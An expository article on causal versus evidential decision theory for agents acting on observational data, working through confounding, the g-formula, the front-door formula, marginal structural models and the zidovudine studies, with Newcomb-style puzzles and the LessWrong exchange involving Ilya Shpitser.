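# Causal inference and decision theory for AI agents that act on observational data

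## The dispute and the terms it uses

Causal inference is the study of how to work out what an action would bring about, often from data collected for other purposes. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Both apply when an agent has to act on observational data, which are records of actions someone else chose and the outcomes that followed. For example, an agent deciding whether to give a patient a drug might have a hospital's files on who received the drug and who died. The agent wants to know what will happen if it gives the drug, but the files only show what happened when doctors chose who received it.

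Decision theorists disagree about how to choose in such a position. Both main camps tell the agent to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities conditional on taking the action. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent instead treats its action as an intervention, meaning that the action is set from outside and no longer determined by its usual causes.

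In 2013 the disagreement surfaced on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. A post defended EDT by arguing that the standard counterexamples describe agents who estimate probabilities badly. In the post's account, these agents treat themselves as random draws from everyone who ever performed the action, when they should choose a better reference class (the set of past cases from which an agent estimates the probabilities for its own case). Ilya Shpitser, a causal-inference researcher, was among those who replied. According to his speaker profile on VideoLectures, he earned his doctorate at UCLA in 2008 under Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, and later became a research fellow in epidemiology at Harvard.

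Shpitser gave a medical example. HIV patients who receive HAART, a combination of antiretroviral drugs, die more often than patients who do not, because the people who get it are already very sick. The records leave out how sick each patient was. An agent that simply compared the death rates would conclude that the drug was killing people, and Shpitser took EDT to amount to that comparison. An agent that properly accounted for the patients' health would get the right answer, but in his view it would no longer be following EDT. He added that talk of AIXI and of agents that read source code seemed to him "a bit sterile" because it was so far from the problems people want to solve, such as whether an actual drug is killing actual patients. Another participant objected that people with real problems can usually get more information, and that what to do with a fixed amount of it is still an open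 and interesting question. Shpitser replied that in medicine and statistics one mostly has to draw conclusions from the data set one has, flaws included.

The exchange mixes two questions. The first is what causal reasoning adds to an agent's decision beyond conditional probabilities. The second is whether idealised theories of agents are worth studying, or are too remote from problems like the HIV case to help with them. Someone could agree with Shpitser on one question but not the other, for example by thinking that only causal reasoning leads to the right decision about the drug but that AIXI is still worth studying.

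### Records, trials and confounders

In a randomised trial, a coin toss or something equivalent decides who gets the treatment, so a patient's health cannot influence the decision. Apart from chance, the treated and untreated groups differ only in the treatment, and the treatment explains any difference in their outcomes.

Observational data carry no such guarantee. Doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, and whatever leads people to a treatment may also affect how they fare afterwards. A confounder is a common cause of an action and the outcome. It makes the two correlate even when the action has no effect, and it can also hide a real effect or make it appear reversed.

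Records of two treatments for kidney stones give an example of confounding. In the figures that *Causal Confirmation Measures* reproduces, treatment B succeeded in 83% of cases and treatment A in 78%, so a patient who looked only at the totals would choose B. But A did better both among patients with small stones and among patients with large ones. This can happen only if a larger share of A's patients had stones that were harder to treat. Stone size is the confounder, and statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

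### Conditioning and intervening

To correct for a confounder an agent needs to know that it is one, and a table of frequencies does not contain that information. A causal graph does. It is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, without loops, and each variable in it has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes, its "parents". Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any combination of values:

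P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. An intervention, written do(x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. The usual causes of X lose their hold on it, and every other mechanism in the graph carries on as before. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, count a graph of this kind as causal if the result of any intervention follows from what they call the truncated factorisation formula. For an intervention on a single variable X it reads:

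P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), multiplying over every variable except X

This formula applies to combinations of values in which X equals x; all others have probability zero. It is the ordinary product without the factor that described how X normally comes about.

Three variables are enough to see it work. Let Z be how ill a patient is, X whether the patient gets a drug, and Y whether the patient dies. Illness influences both the prescription and the death, and the drug influences the death, so the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The ordinary product is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Striking out P(x | z), the doctors' prescribing habit, and summing over the levels of illness gives

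P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

while the ordinary conditional probability, which is what one gets by looking up the treated patients and counting deaths, is

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The two sums use the same death rates but weight the levels of illness differently. Under intervention, the weight on each level is its share among all patients, while under conditioning it is its share among patients who got the drug. Here are invented figures for 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, whose doctors gave the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

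| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 200 of 400 died (50%) | 60 of 100 died (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| Conditioning: everyone in the column | 205 of 500 died (41%) | 100 of 500 died (20%) |
| Intervening: weights of one half each | 27.5% would die | 35% would die |

Conditioning makes the drug appear to double the death rate, but under the intervention formula it saves 75 lives per thousand. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the kidney stone data in the same way, using each stone size's share among all patients, and treatment A then does better overall, as it did in each group. In a randomised trial, the agent would need no correction. Assigning treatment by coin toss makes X independent of Z, so P(z | x) equals P(z) and the two sums are equal.

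Suppose instead, with every number in the table unchanged, that the nurses recorded illness after the treatment and that the drug itself makes people ill. The graph then has X → Z in place of Z → X. X has no parents, so the factor to remove is P(x), leaving P(z | x) P(y | x, z), which sums over z to P(y | x). Under this graph, the drug raises the death rate from 20% to 41%. The same thousand records therefore support opposite advice under the two graphs, and collecting more records of the same kind would not show which graph is correct.

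The agent has to get the graph from somewhere else, for instance from the order in which things happened, from knowledge of how doctors prescribe, or from experiments. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the do-operator is undefined until someone specifies a causal graph. Even with a graph, the records may lack a variable that the formula needs. Identification means showing that one can still compute the effect of an intervention from the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables. In Shpitser's HIV example, which is of this harder kind, treatment has two stages and the records omit the patients' underlying health.

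### Two rules for choosing

Everitt and his co-authors also set the two decision theories on a single graph, and it has the same shape as the drug example. A hidden state s, which the agent cannot see, influences both the agent's action a and the outcome e, and the action influences the outcome too. With u(e) for the utility of the outcome, the rules are:

EDT: choose the a that maximises Σ_e P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

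CDT: choose the a that maximises Σ_e P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s)

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor, the probability of the hidden state s. An agent that follows EDT uses P(s | a), treating the action it is considering as evidence about s, while an agent that follows CDT keeps its prior belief, P(s). If the action carries no information about s, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two agents act alike.

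CDT predates this notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to a 1972 letter to David Lewis, in which Robert Stalnaker suggested that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to do this, that would follow". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Instead of using conditionals, Brian Skyrms averaged over the possible states of everything outside the agent's influence. Everitt and colleagues rewrite this version with Pearl's do. Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's present act. The versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

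The first argument for EDT is that it does not need the concept of causation. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes that conditional probability is well understood, while causation is so contested that Bertrand Russell wanted to drop it from philosophy altogether. The chapter adds that, on Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility, the evidential expected utility of an act is how desirable it would be for the act to be true, and it sounds odd to say that a rational agent should pick the less desirable of two acts. Causal theorists reply that an act can be desirable merely because it is evidence of something good, even though choosing it does nothing to bring that good thing about.

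The probabilities in both rules are the agent's own degrees of belief, and neither rule specifies how to derive them from records. Shpitser used the raw frequencies as EDT's probabilities. His opponents argued that an EDT agent should not adopt those frequencies as its beliefs, and the two sides' dispute about reference classes was over this point.

Philosophers test the two theories on cases where they give different answers. The philosopher Reuben Stern defines a Newcomb problem as a choice in which one option dominates the others according to CDT but EDT counts against it.

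In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion (a gene, in some tellings) causes both cancer and the inclination to smoke, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. The textbook gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and has the agent believe that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. The expected utility is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 conditional on smoking and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 conditional on abstaining, so an EDT agent with these beliefs abstains from a harmless pleasure. A CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer for both acts. Whatever that probability is, the expected utility of smoking is exactly 1 higher, so the agent smokes.

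Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent is offered a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the agent is 95% confident that the predictor got its choice right, taking the opaque box alone has an evidential expected utility of 950,000 and taking both has 51,000, so an EDT agent takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent takes both because its choice can't change the contents, and taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box is empty.

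Each puzzle repeats the structure of the drug records. The smoker's lesion and the trait that the predictor detects in the agent facing the boxes play the same role as severity of illness in the table. The textbook's Newcomb problem also includes observational data on many people who have already faced the boxes, and nearly all of those who took one box left with a million. Hardly anyone would withhold a useful drug because the patients who got it were sicker to begin with, but there is no such agreement about Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

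Their own standard is whether the agent gets the most utility. By that standard, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails in the lesion case. Because everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer, they retell the lesion case with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Causal theorists reject this standard, replying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The textbook adds that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both boxes. Comparing winnings probably cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed in the comparison. Agents who take both boxes always get $1,000 more than agents who face the same contents and take one, but as a group, those who take one box are far richer.

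The problem arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher evidential expected utility if the predictor is equally reliable about both choices and is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues give the everyday example of employers guessing whether an employee is trustworthy. They expect predictions about software to be more accurate, because a predictor may be able to read the source code.

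### Two idealised agents

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly. It weights every computable environment by its simplicity and acts to maximise expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) classes it as "dualistic" because it sits outside its environment and interacts with it only in set ways. This separation leaves no obvious place for a lesion that influences the agent's own choices.

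A source-code-aware agent can inspect its own program or another agent's and reason about what that program will output. When such an agent plays against a copy of itself, the copy cooperates exactly when the agent does. Everitt and colleagues point out that this link is logical and not causal, so the causal graphs used in their version of CDT omit it.

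## Deciding on a treatment from observational records

Shpitser supported his objection to EDT with four problems in medical decision-making. In each one, an agent has records of past patients and must decide whether to treat a new patient from the same cohort, about whom it has no other information. The goal is to prevent deaths or, in the last problem, a cancer. The problems leave out most of what makes such work hard in practice. The agent knows the correct causal graph and has so many records that chance doesn't affect the frequencies, so it only has to work out which frequencies to combine. Shpitser challenged defenders of EDT to solve all four problems without causal vocabulary, but whether they can is a separate question from what the right answers are.

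### A randomised trial and a recorded confounder

The simplest problem is a trial in which chance decides who gets a drug. The graph is A → Y, where A is the drug and Y is death, and the agent should give the drug if

P(death | A = yes) < P(death | A = no)

The raw death rates need no correction, as in any randomised trial. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) explains this using potential outcomes, the outcomes a patient would have under each possible treatment. These are fixed characteristics of the patient, like genes, so a coin toss cannot be related to them.

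In the next problem doctors choose who gets the drug after reading each patient's case history C, and the file preserves everything they used. The arrows are C → A, C → Y and A → Y. The agent should give the drug if

Σ_c P(death | A = yes, c) P(c) < Σ_c P(death | A = no, c) P(c)

This is the adjustment for illness from the previous section, with the case history in place of severity. Among patients with identical histories, doctors' reasons for treating some and not others were unrelated to the patients' prospects, so each such group works as a small randomised trial. The agent averages the death rates across groups, weighted by each group's share of the cohort, because it has not seen the new patient's history. If it knew the history, it would compare the death rates of treated and untreated patients who share it.

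### HAART in two stages

The HIV problem has two treatment decisions. A coin toss determines whether a patient gets HAART at the start (A0). Later, doctors record the patient's vital signs (L) and use them, together with the earlier treatment, to decide whether to give HAART again (A1). Then the patient survives or dies (Y). The arrows are A0 → L, A0 → A1, L → A1, A0 → Y and A1 → Y. There are also arrows to L and Y from the patient's unrecorded health status (U).

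Poor underlying health (U) leads to poor vitals (L), which prompt doctors to treat, and it also leads to death. U is therefore a common cause of the second treatment and the outcome, but it affects the treatment only through L, which is in the records. The usual adjustment for L, used in the previous problem, gives the wrong answer here because L is also an effect of the first treatment. Epidemiologists call a variable like L a time-varying confounder.

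James Robins, a physician turned epidemiologist, solved this problem in the 1980s. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, he had co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases, where lawyers asked him whether chemicals at work had probably caused a death. Most biostatisticians then held that only randomised trials could show causation, but nobody can ethically assign workers to a poison at random. Workers' records were also hard to interpret because people who become disabled tend to leave their jobs. Leaving a job is a sign of poor health, ends the worker's exposure, and may itself result from earlier exposure.

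Robins's 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, showed that standard analyses of such data may underestimate the harm of an exposure whether or not they adjust for workers leaving their jobs. He reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that arsenic raised mortality from lung cancer and from all causes, an effect the standard methods had missed.

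His solution was the g-formula, which computes the effect of a sequence of treatments from observational data. The records factor into P(a0) P(l | a0) P(a1 | a0, l) P(y | a0, l, a1). Removing the two factors that describe how patients came to be treated, and summing over the vitals, leaves

P(y | do(a0, a1)) = Σ_l P(y | a0, l, a1) P(l | a0)

The agent should choose the pair of treatments for which this calculation gives the lowest probability of death. Pearl later called the same operation truncated factorisation. Richardson and Rotnitzky add that Robins already had a notation for interventions, writing "g =" where Pearl would write "do".

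U does not appear in the formula, although it influences both the vitals and the outcome. To see why the agent can do without it, start from the full graph. Removing the treatment factors there leaves

Σ_u Σ_l P(u) P(l | a0, u) P(y | a0, a1, u)

The coin toss makes A0 independent of U, so P(u) P(l | a0, u) equals P(l | a0) P(u | a0, l). The doctors decided on the second treatment from a0 and l alone, so among patients with the same a0 and l, those who got it are no frailer than those who did not, and P(u | a0, l) equals P(u | a0, l, a1). Averaging the death rates over this last distribution gives P(y | a0, l, a1), and the sum becomes the g-formula. Robins saw the data as five trials: the original and four nested inside it, one for each combination of first treatment and vitals. In each nested trial, the second treatment is effectively random.

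### A worked example

These figures are made up for illustration. Half the patients are frail (U = 1), but nobody records which. A fair coin decides who gets the first treatment. Vitals are then poor in 40% of robust patients and 80% of frail ones without the treatment, and in 20% and 60% with it. Doctors give the second treatment to 90% of patients with poor vitals and 10% of those with good vitals. Without treatment, robust patients die with probability 0.2 and frail ones with probability 0.7. Each treatment lowers that probability by 0.05, so giving both saves an average of ten lives per hundred patients, whether they are robust or frail.

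An agent with the records of 10,000 patients, but without this description, would find that 2,100 got both treatments and 2,100 got neither. The table splits them by their vitals and shows the weight that each of three calculations gives each row.

| Treatments | Vitals | Died | Weight in raw rate | Weight in ordinary adjustment | Weight in g-formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Poor | 855 of 1,800 (47.5%) | 86% | 50% | 40% |
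| Both | Good | 80 of 300 (26.7%) | 14% | 50% | 60% |
| Neither | Poor | 160 of 300 (53.3%) | 14% | 50% | 60% |
| Neither | Good | 585 of 1,800 (32.5%) | 86% | 50% | 40% |

The weights in the last column are P(L | A0). Of the patients who had a first treatment, 40% then had poor vitals, compared with 60% of those who did not. Ordinary adjustment uses P(L), the share of all patients with poor vitals, which is 50%. The three calculations give different death rates because they compare groups with different proportions of frail patients.

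| Calculation | Death rate, both | Death rate, neither | Frail, both | Frail, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 44.5% | 35.5% | 69% | 31% |
| Ordinary adjustment | 37.1% | 42.9% | 54% | 46% |
| g-formula | 35% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The raw rates make the second treatment look as if it kills nine patients in a hundred. This is ordinary confounding, as in the earlier table of severe and mild cases. Doctors gave the treatment mostly to patients with poor vitals, and most of those patients were frail.

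The ordinary adjustment makes a subtler error. It compares treated and untreated patients with the same vitals, but the treated patients are more often frail. Among patients with poor vitals, 75% of those treated early are frail, against 67% of those who were not, because poor vitals despite treatment suggest frailty. Among patients with good vitals, the figures are 33% and 25%, because the drug has lifted some frail patients into that group. Within each level of vitals, the agent therefore estimates a benefit of 5.8 points instead of 10, and averaging the levels with equal weights cannot correct the estimate. The g-formula uses the same death rates but weights them by how common each level of vitals is after each first treatment, so that frail patients make up half of each weighted group.

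In this example the ordinary adjustment still favours treatment, but it would not if the drugs had side effects as bad as, say, seven deaths in a hundred. If the drugs improved vitals but had no effect on survival, the same adjustment would give an estimate of four deaths caused by the drugs per hundred patients. In other examples, where the vitals themselves affect survival, it would also leave out any benefit of the first treatment that came through better vitals.

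Shpitser asked for a fixed schedule, but an agent that will see the patient's vitals before the second decision can choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may meet. An example is "treat now, and again only if vitals are poor". The agent can calculate the death rate under this policy with the g-formula, whose "g" stands for generalised regimes like this one, by putting in the treatment that the policy assigns to each level of vitals. The result is 38%, which is worse than always treating, because these imaginary drugs help everyone equally. Real drugs can be toxic, and Richardson and Rotnitzky remark that the best policy for them nearly always depends on how the patient responds.

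### An unrecorded confounder and a recorded mediator

In the last of the four problems, the agent has no record of the confounder or of any variable between it and the treatment. In Shpitser's hypothetical example, people eat faeces to protect against stomach cancer. If the practice (A) works, it does so by introducing beneficial gut bacteria (W), which lower the risk of cancer (Y). People who choose to do this are unusual and may be more prone to cancer for unrecorded reasons (U). The arrows are A → W → Y, with U → A and U → Y.

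Adjusting for U is impossible, but the agent can measure the effect in two steps. Nothing confounds A and W, so the effect of the practice on the bacteria is simply P(w | a). The bacteria and cancer do have a common cause, since U influences the practice and the practice influences the bacteria, but that connection runs entirely through A, which the records contain. Adjusting for A gives the effect of the bacteria on cancer, Σ_a′ P(y | w, a′) P(a′). Chaining the two steps gives what Pearl's followers call the front-door formula:

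P(y | do(a)) = Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_a′ P(y | w, a′) P(a′)

The second sum runs over both values of a′, so it includes people in the records with A = yes and people with A = no, whichever action a the agent is considering. The agent should recommend the treatment if the formula gives a lower probability of cancer for A = yes than for A = no.

A hypothetical example shows how much the front-door estimate can differ from the raw rates. Suppose half the population is predisposed to cancer, and 80% of them and 20% of the others follow the practice. The bacteria are present in 90% of people who follow it and 10% of people who don't. Without the bacteria, 60% of the predisposed and 20% of the others get cancer, and the bacteria lower each risk by ten percentage points. In the records, 43% of those who follow the practice get cancer, compared with 27% of those who don't. The front-door formula gives 31%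 and 39%, which are the true rates if everyone followed the practice and if no one did. The agent can compute them without knowing who was predisposed.

The formula depends on a strong assumption about the graph. It would generally be wrong if the practice affected cancer by any route besides the bacteria, or if something unrecorded influenced both the bacteria and either the practice or the cancer. An agent that adjusted for W as though it were a case history would also get the wrong answer, because the practice's whole effect on cancer passes through W.

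### Which effects the records can reveal

These four solutions are cases of identification, and finding a new trick for every graph would be tedious. In 2002, Jin Tian and Pearl published an algorithm that takes a graph with hidden variables and searches for a formula for the treatment's effect in terms of the recorded ones. In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl, and separately Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, showed that the algorithm is complete: if it fails to find a formula, no formula exists. An agent with the right graph can therefore learn whether its records are enough before it computes the effect. Sometimes they are not, and Richardson and Rotnitzky give the plainest example, in which doctors choose treatments using something unrecorded that also predicts survival.

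Small details of the causal graph can determine whether an effect can be calculated from the records, as one of Robins's examples shows. In a study of rubber workers exposed to formaldehyde, people with sensitive eyes could avoid the chemical when they were hired, and they were also more likely to quit later. Eye sensitivity was therefore an unrecorded common cause of first exposure and later employment. Lung cancer, also unrecorded, made people quit and die. The effect of exposure on employment cannot be calculated from these records. But sensitive eyes have no bearing on lung cancer, so the g-formula still gives the right effect of exposure on death, even though neither of the two factors it combines describes a causal effect by itself in this case.

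### Zidovudine and survival

The two-stage problem simplifies one that epidemiologists have worked on with real patients. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, studied an early HIV drug given alone, before the combinations that Shpitser had in mind. They drew on the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, which examined homosexual and bisexual men in four areas of the United States every six months. They analyzed data from the 2,178 men who had HIV but no AIDS-defining illness and no antiretroviral treatment when follow-up began. Over a median of 69 months, 1,296 of the men started zidovudine and 750 died.

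The CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that HIV destroys, had the same role as the vitals in the example. A low count predicted death and led doctors to prescribe zidovudine, which affected later counts. The example had two decisions, whereas here there was one for every month of follow-up, and the records contained several blood counts and symptoms besides CD4.

With that much detail, the g-formula is hard to use directly. No study is large enough to provide a death rate for every possible history, so the analyst has to fit statistical models to both of the formula's factors. Robins found a problem with this approach when the treatment has no effect. Each factor will generally still vary with the first treatment, for the same reason that treated and untreated patients with equal vitals differed in frailty, and these variations have to cancel exactly in the sum. The usual models generally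 cannot make them cancel, so an analyst with a large enough study would be practically certain to find an effect that does not exist. Robins called this the null paradox.

In *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) therefore proposed to model treatment assignment instead. A marginal structural model describes what the death rate would be if everyone followed a given treatment history. To fit it, the analyst weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of getting the treatments they actually got, given their records up to each decision.

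The constructed example shows why the weighting works. For the 1,800 patients who had poor vitals and got both treatments, the probability of getting both was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so each counts as 1/0.45, or about 2.2 people. For the 300 with good vitals, the probability was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so each counts as 20. The weighted group has 10,000 members, 4,000 with poor vitals and 6,000 with good vitals, and 3,500 of the 10,000 die. This matches the 35% from the g-formula, and the same calculation for patients who got neither treatment gives 45%. In the weighted population, which epidemiologists call a pseudopopulation, vitals no longer predict who gets the second treatment, so a plain comparison of death rates gives the causal effect. Hernán and colleagues point out that weighting and the g-formula give identical results when, as here, the variables take few values and the records are plentiful.

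The researchers estimated, for each month, the probability that a man in the cohort with a given history would start zidovudine. After two years, some men had a treatment history so unusual for someone with their records that each would have counted as 500 people. To keep a few men from dominating the result, the researchers gave each man a "stabilised" weight, which was his probability of treatment given only his condition at the start, divided by his probability given everything recorded since. After two years, these weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. A second set of weights corrected for men who dropped out of the study.

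They reported the results as mortality rate ratios, the death rate on zidovudine divided by the death rate off it.

| Analysis | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Adjusted for condition at the start | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Also adjusted in the ordinary way for later measurements | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

An agent that used the unadjusted ratio would conclude that zidovudine more than tripled the death rate. Adjusting for the men's condition at the start removes only part of the confounding, because most of the decisions to treat came later, as CD4 counts fell. When the weights account for the later measurements, the drug appears to cut the death rate by about 30%.

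Hernán and colleagues deny that the ratio of 0.4, which looks more favorable to the drug, measures any causal effect. In their illustration, a man's supply of bone marrow stem cells, which nobody recorded, affects both his red blood cell count and his survival. Comparing men with equal counts then makes past zidovudine look protective even if it has no effect on survival. If the drug lowers the count, for example, it may be the cause of a treated man's low count, while an untreated man with the same count is more likely to be short of stem cells. In the constructed example, by contrast, the ordinary adjustment made a good treatment look worse. Because the bias can go in either direction, an agent can't simply correct for it.

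### Comparison with the trials

Randomised trials of zidovudine provide some check on these estimates. In *Concorde* (1994), the Concorde Coordinating Committee reported on 1,749 people with HIV and no symptoms. Half started zidovudine immediately, and the other half waited until they fell ill or their CD4 counts stayed low. After three years, 92% of those treated immediately and 94% of those who waited were alive, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Zidovudine, didanosine, and zalcitabine in the treatment of HIV infection* (1999), the HIV Trialists' Collaborative Group pooled nine trials that compared immediate with deferred treatment. Immediate treatment halved the rate at which the disease progressed in the first year, but this advantage faded, and survival was similar throughout, with a rate ratio for death of 1.04 (interval 0.94 to 1.15).

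This result need not contradict the 0.7 from the cohort, because the two come from different comparisons. The marginal structural model compares taking zidovudine continuously with never taking it, while the trials compared starting early with starting late. In the pooled trials, 61% of the deferred group began antiretroviral treatment, typically after a little over two years. Those patients usually waited until the drug seemed necessary, so both groups had access to it at the stage of illness where it might do most good. *Understanding AZT and AIDS*, from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), mentions a measured benefit in patients who already had symptoms. The cohort estimate would include such a benefit, but the trials of early treatment would mostly miss it.

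The trials do make the ratios of 3.6 and 2.3 very hard to believe. Patients in Concorde's immediate group spent 81% of their time before serious symptoms on zidovudine, compared with 16% in the deferred group, so a drug that doubled or tripled the death rate would have produced a visible difference in deaths between the groups. The apparent harm in the raw records was therefore almost certainly due to confounding, as Shpitser claimed for HAART. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Before rounding, the interval is 0.57 to 0.96 with the stabilised weights, which just excludes no effect, but 0.54 to 1.05 with the plain weights, which includes it. A modest amount of leftover confounding could account for the remaining apparent benefit.

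A closer check would use the cohort to compare the same policies as the trials. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a later extension of the weighting method that does this. It estimates survival under rules of the form "start treatment when the CD4 count first falls below x" for any x up to 600. Doctors needed an answer in that form. According to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the controversy, American guidelines set the threshold at 500 in 1987, lowered it to 350 in 2001 and 200 in 2003, raised it to 350 in 2007 and 500 in 2009, and dropped it in 2013. Concorde's surprising result was one reason many scientists and clinicians had hesitated to recommend early treatment.

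### What the agent has to assume

Shpitser gave his agent the correct graph, but a real agent has to justify the graph it uses. For instance, the g-formula requires the vitals to come before the second decision, and the front-door formula requires the whole effect to pass through the bacteria. Hernán and colleagues also had to assume that the dates in their files were accurate and that their models of treatment, dropout and survival had the right form.

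The assumption that fails most easily is that no unrecorded cause of the outcome directly influences treatment. In the HAART problem, unrecorded health status does not bias the estimate because doctors respond only to the recorded vitals. Suppose instead that the doctors in the constructed example could recognize frailty, which the records omit, and gave the second treatment to 90% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones, whatever their vitals. The true death rates would still be 35% with two treatments and 45% with none. But an agent that applied the g-formula to the resulting records would get 53.8% and 26.2%, and would withhold a drug that saves lives. Hernán and colleagues call the assumption untestable and admit that in practice it "would never be precisely or sometimes even approximately true". They recommend checking how much the estimate changes as the assumption fails by larger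 amounts. Records can sometimes put bounds on an effect even when they cannot determine it exactly.

The g-formula and the weights also require that every treatment under consideration was possible for every kind of patient in the records. If doctors in the example had always treated patients with poor vitals, there would be no untreated patients in that row instead of 300, and the agent would have no death rate to put into the formula for "neither". The weights would also fail, because a probability of zero has no inverse. Robins's workers present this problem, since anyone who has left the factory is certain to have no further exposure, and Hernán and colleagues advise against using marginal structural models in such studies. When a treatment is possible but very rare for some kind of patient, the estimate for all patients of that kind depends on a few individuals with very large weights,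 and the confidence interval may be very wide and also wrong.

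## What an evidential agent should condition on

Shpitser's four problems all have solutions, and an agent that knows the causal graph can compute them. He doubted that an EDT agent could find those solutions and still be an EDT agent. His comments on LessWrong amount to an argument with four premises:

1. An EDT agent may use only the joint distribution of the recorded variables, that is, how often each combination of their values occurs.
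2. Different causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution.
3. The right action can differ from one of these graphs to another.
4. An agent that also draws on causal knowledge is following CDT, whatever name it goes by.

An EDT agent therefore chooses the same action under every graph that fits its records, and that action is wrong under some of them. If the agent learns which graph is correct and uses that knowledge, it is no longer following EDT.

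### Different graphs behind the same records

The first table of drug records already fitted two graphs that supported opposite advice. In Shpitser's smallest example of such a pair, either a causes b and b causes c, or the arrows run the other way:

a → b → c: P(a, b, c) = P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b)

a ← b ← c: P(a, b, c) = P(c) P(b | c) P(a | b)

Any distribution that factors according to a → b → c also factors according to a ← b ← c. Suppose a is taking a supplement, b is a high level of some substance in the blood, and c is good health. Under a → b → c, the supplement raises the level and the higher level improves health, so people who want to be healthy should take it. Under a ← b ← c, good health raises the level, the higher level makes people crave the supplement, and taking it doesn't improve their health.

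The HIV example has the same ambiguity if nobody says how the doctors made their decisions. In the constructed records of 10,000 patients, 2,000 got the first treatment and then had poor vitals. Among them, 855 of the 1,800 who got the second treatment died, as did 105 of the 200 who didn't get it. The table gives two explanations.

| | Doctors used only the file | Doctors also noticed frailty |
|---|---|---|
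| Frail patients among the 1,800 treated | 75% | 55% |
| Frail patients among the 200 untreated | 75% | 75% |
| Risk of death with the second treatment | 10% if robust, 60% if frail | 20% if robust, 70% if frail |
| Risk of death without it | 15% if robust, 65% if frail | 15% if robust, 65% if frail |
| Deaths in the records | 855 treated, 105 untreated | 855 treated, 105 untreated |
| Death rate if all 2,000 got it | 47.5% | 48.5% |
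| Death rate if none got it | 52.5% | 43.5% |

If the doctors relied only on the file when choosing treatments, the second treatment saves five patients in a hundred. If they also noticed frailty and tended to treat the more robust patients, the same deaths suggest that it kills five in a hundred. We can choose hidden numbers for the other 8,000 patients so that the rest of the records match too. Shpitser illustrates this gap with a comparison borrowed from Pearl. A full description of how a cup reflects light is enough to draw the cup from any angle, but not to draw it after someone has smashed it.

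An agent that knows only the frequencies therefore can't choose well in both situations. Whether an EDT agent must be limited to the frequencies is still an open question. Shpitser said that he gave CDT the graph and EDT the joint distribution because that was what each theory needed to produce an answer. But a fair comparison would give both agents the same knowledge and examine how each uses it.

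### The agent's act and the doctors' acts

Several participants replied that an EDT agent's degrees of belief need not match the frequencies in a data set. One said that a decision theory uses facts such as a drug's effect, or whether one's shoelaces are undone, but isn't responsible for finding them. Shpitser asked how anyone could make good decisions that way. A participant who sided with him added that most of the work in practical decision analysis is turning a problem into a model, and that the obvious way to get conditional probabilities from records is to count.

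However, counting cases requires judgement about which ones to include. One of Shpitser's opponents asked what his EDT agent would do if half the records described hamsters. Anyone would discard those records because a hamster's survival is little evidence about a human patient's, but a table of frequencies does not contain that reason.

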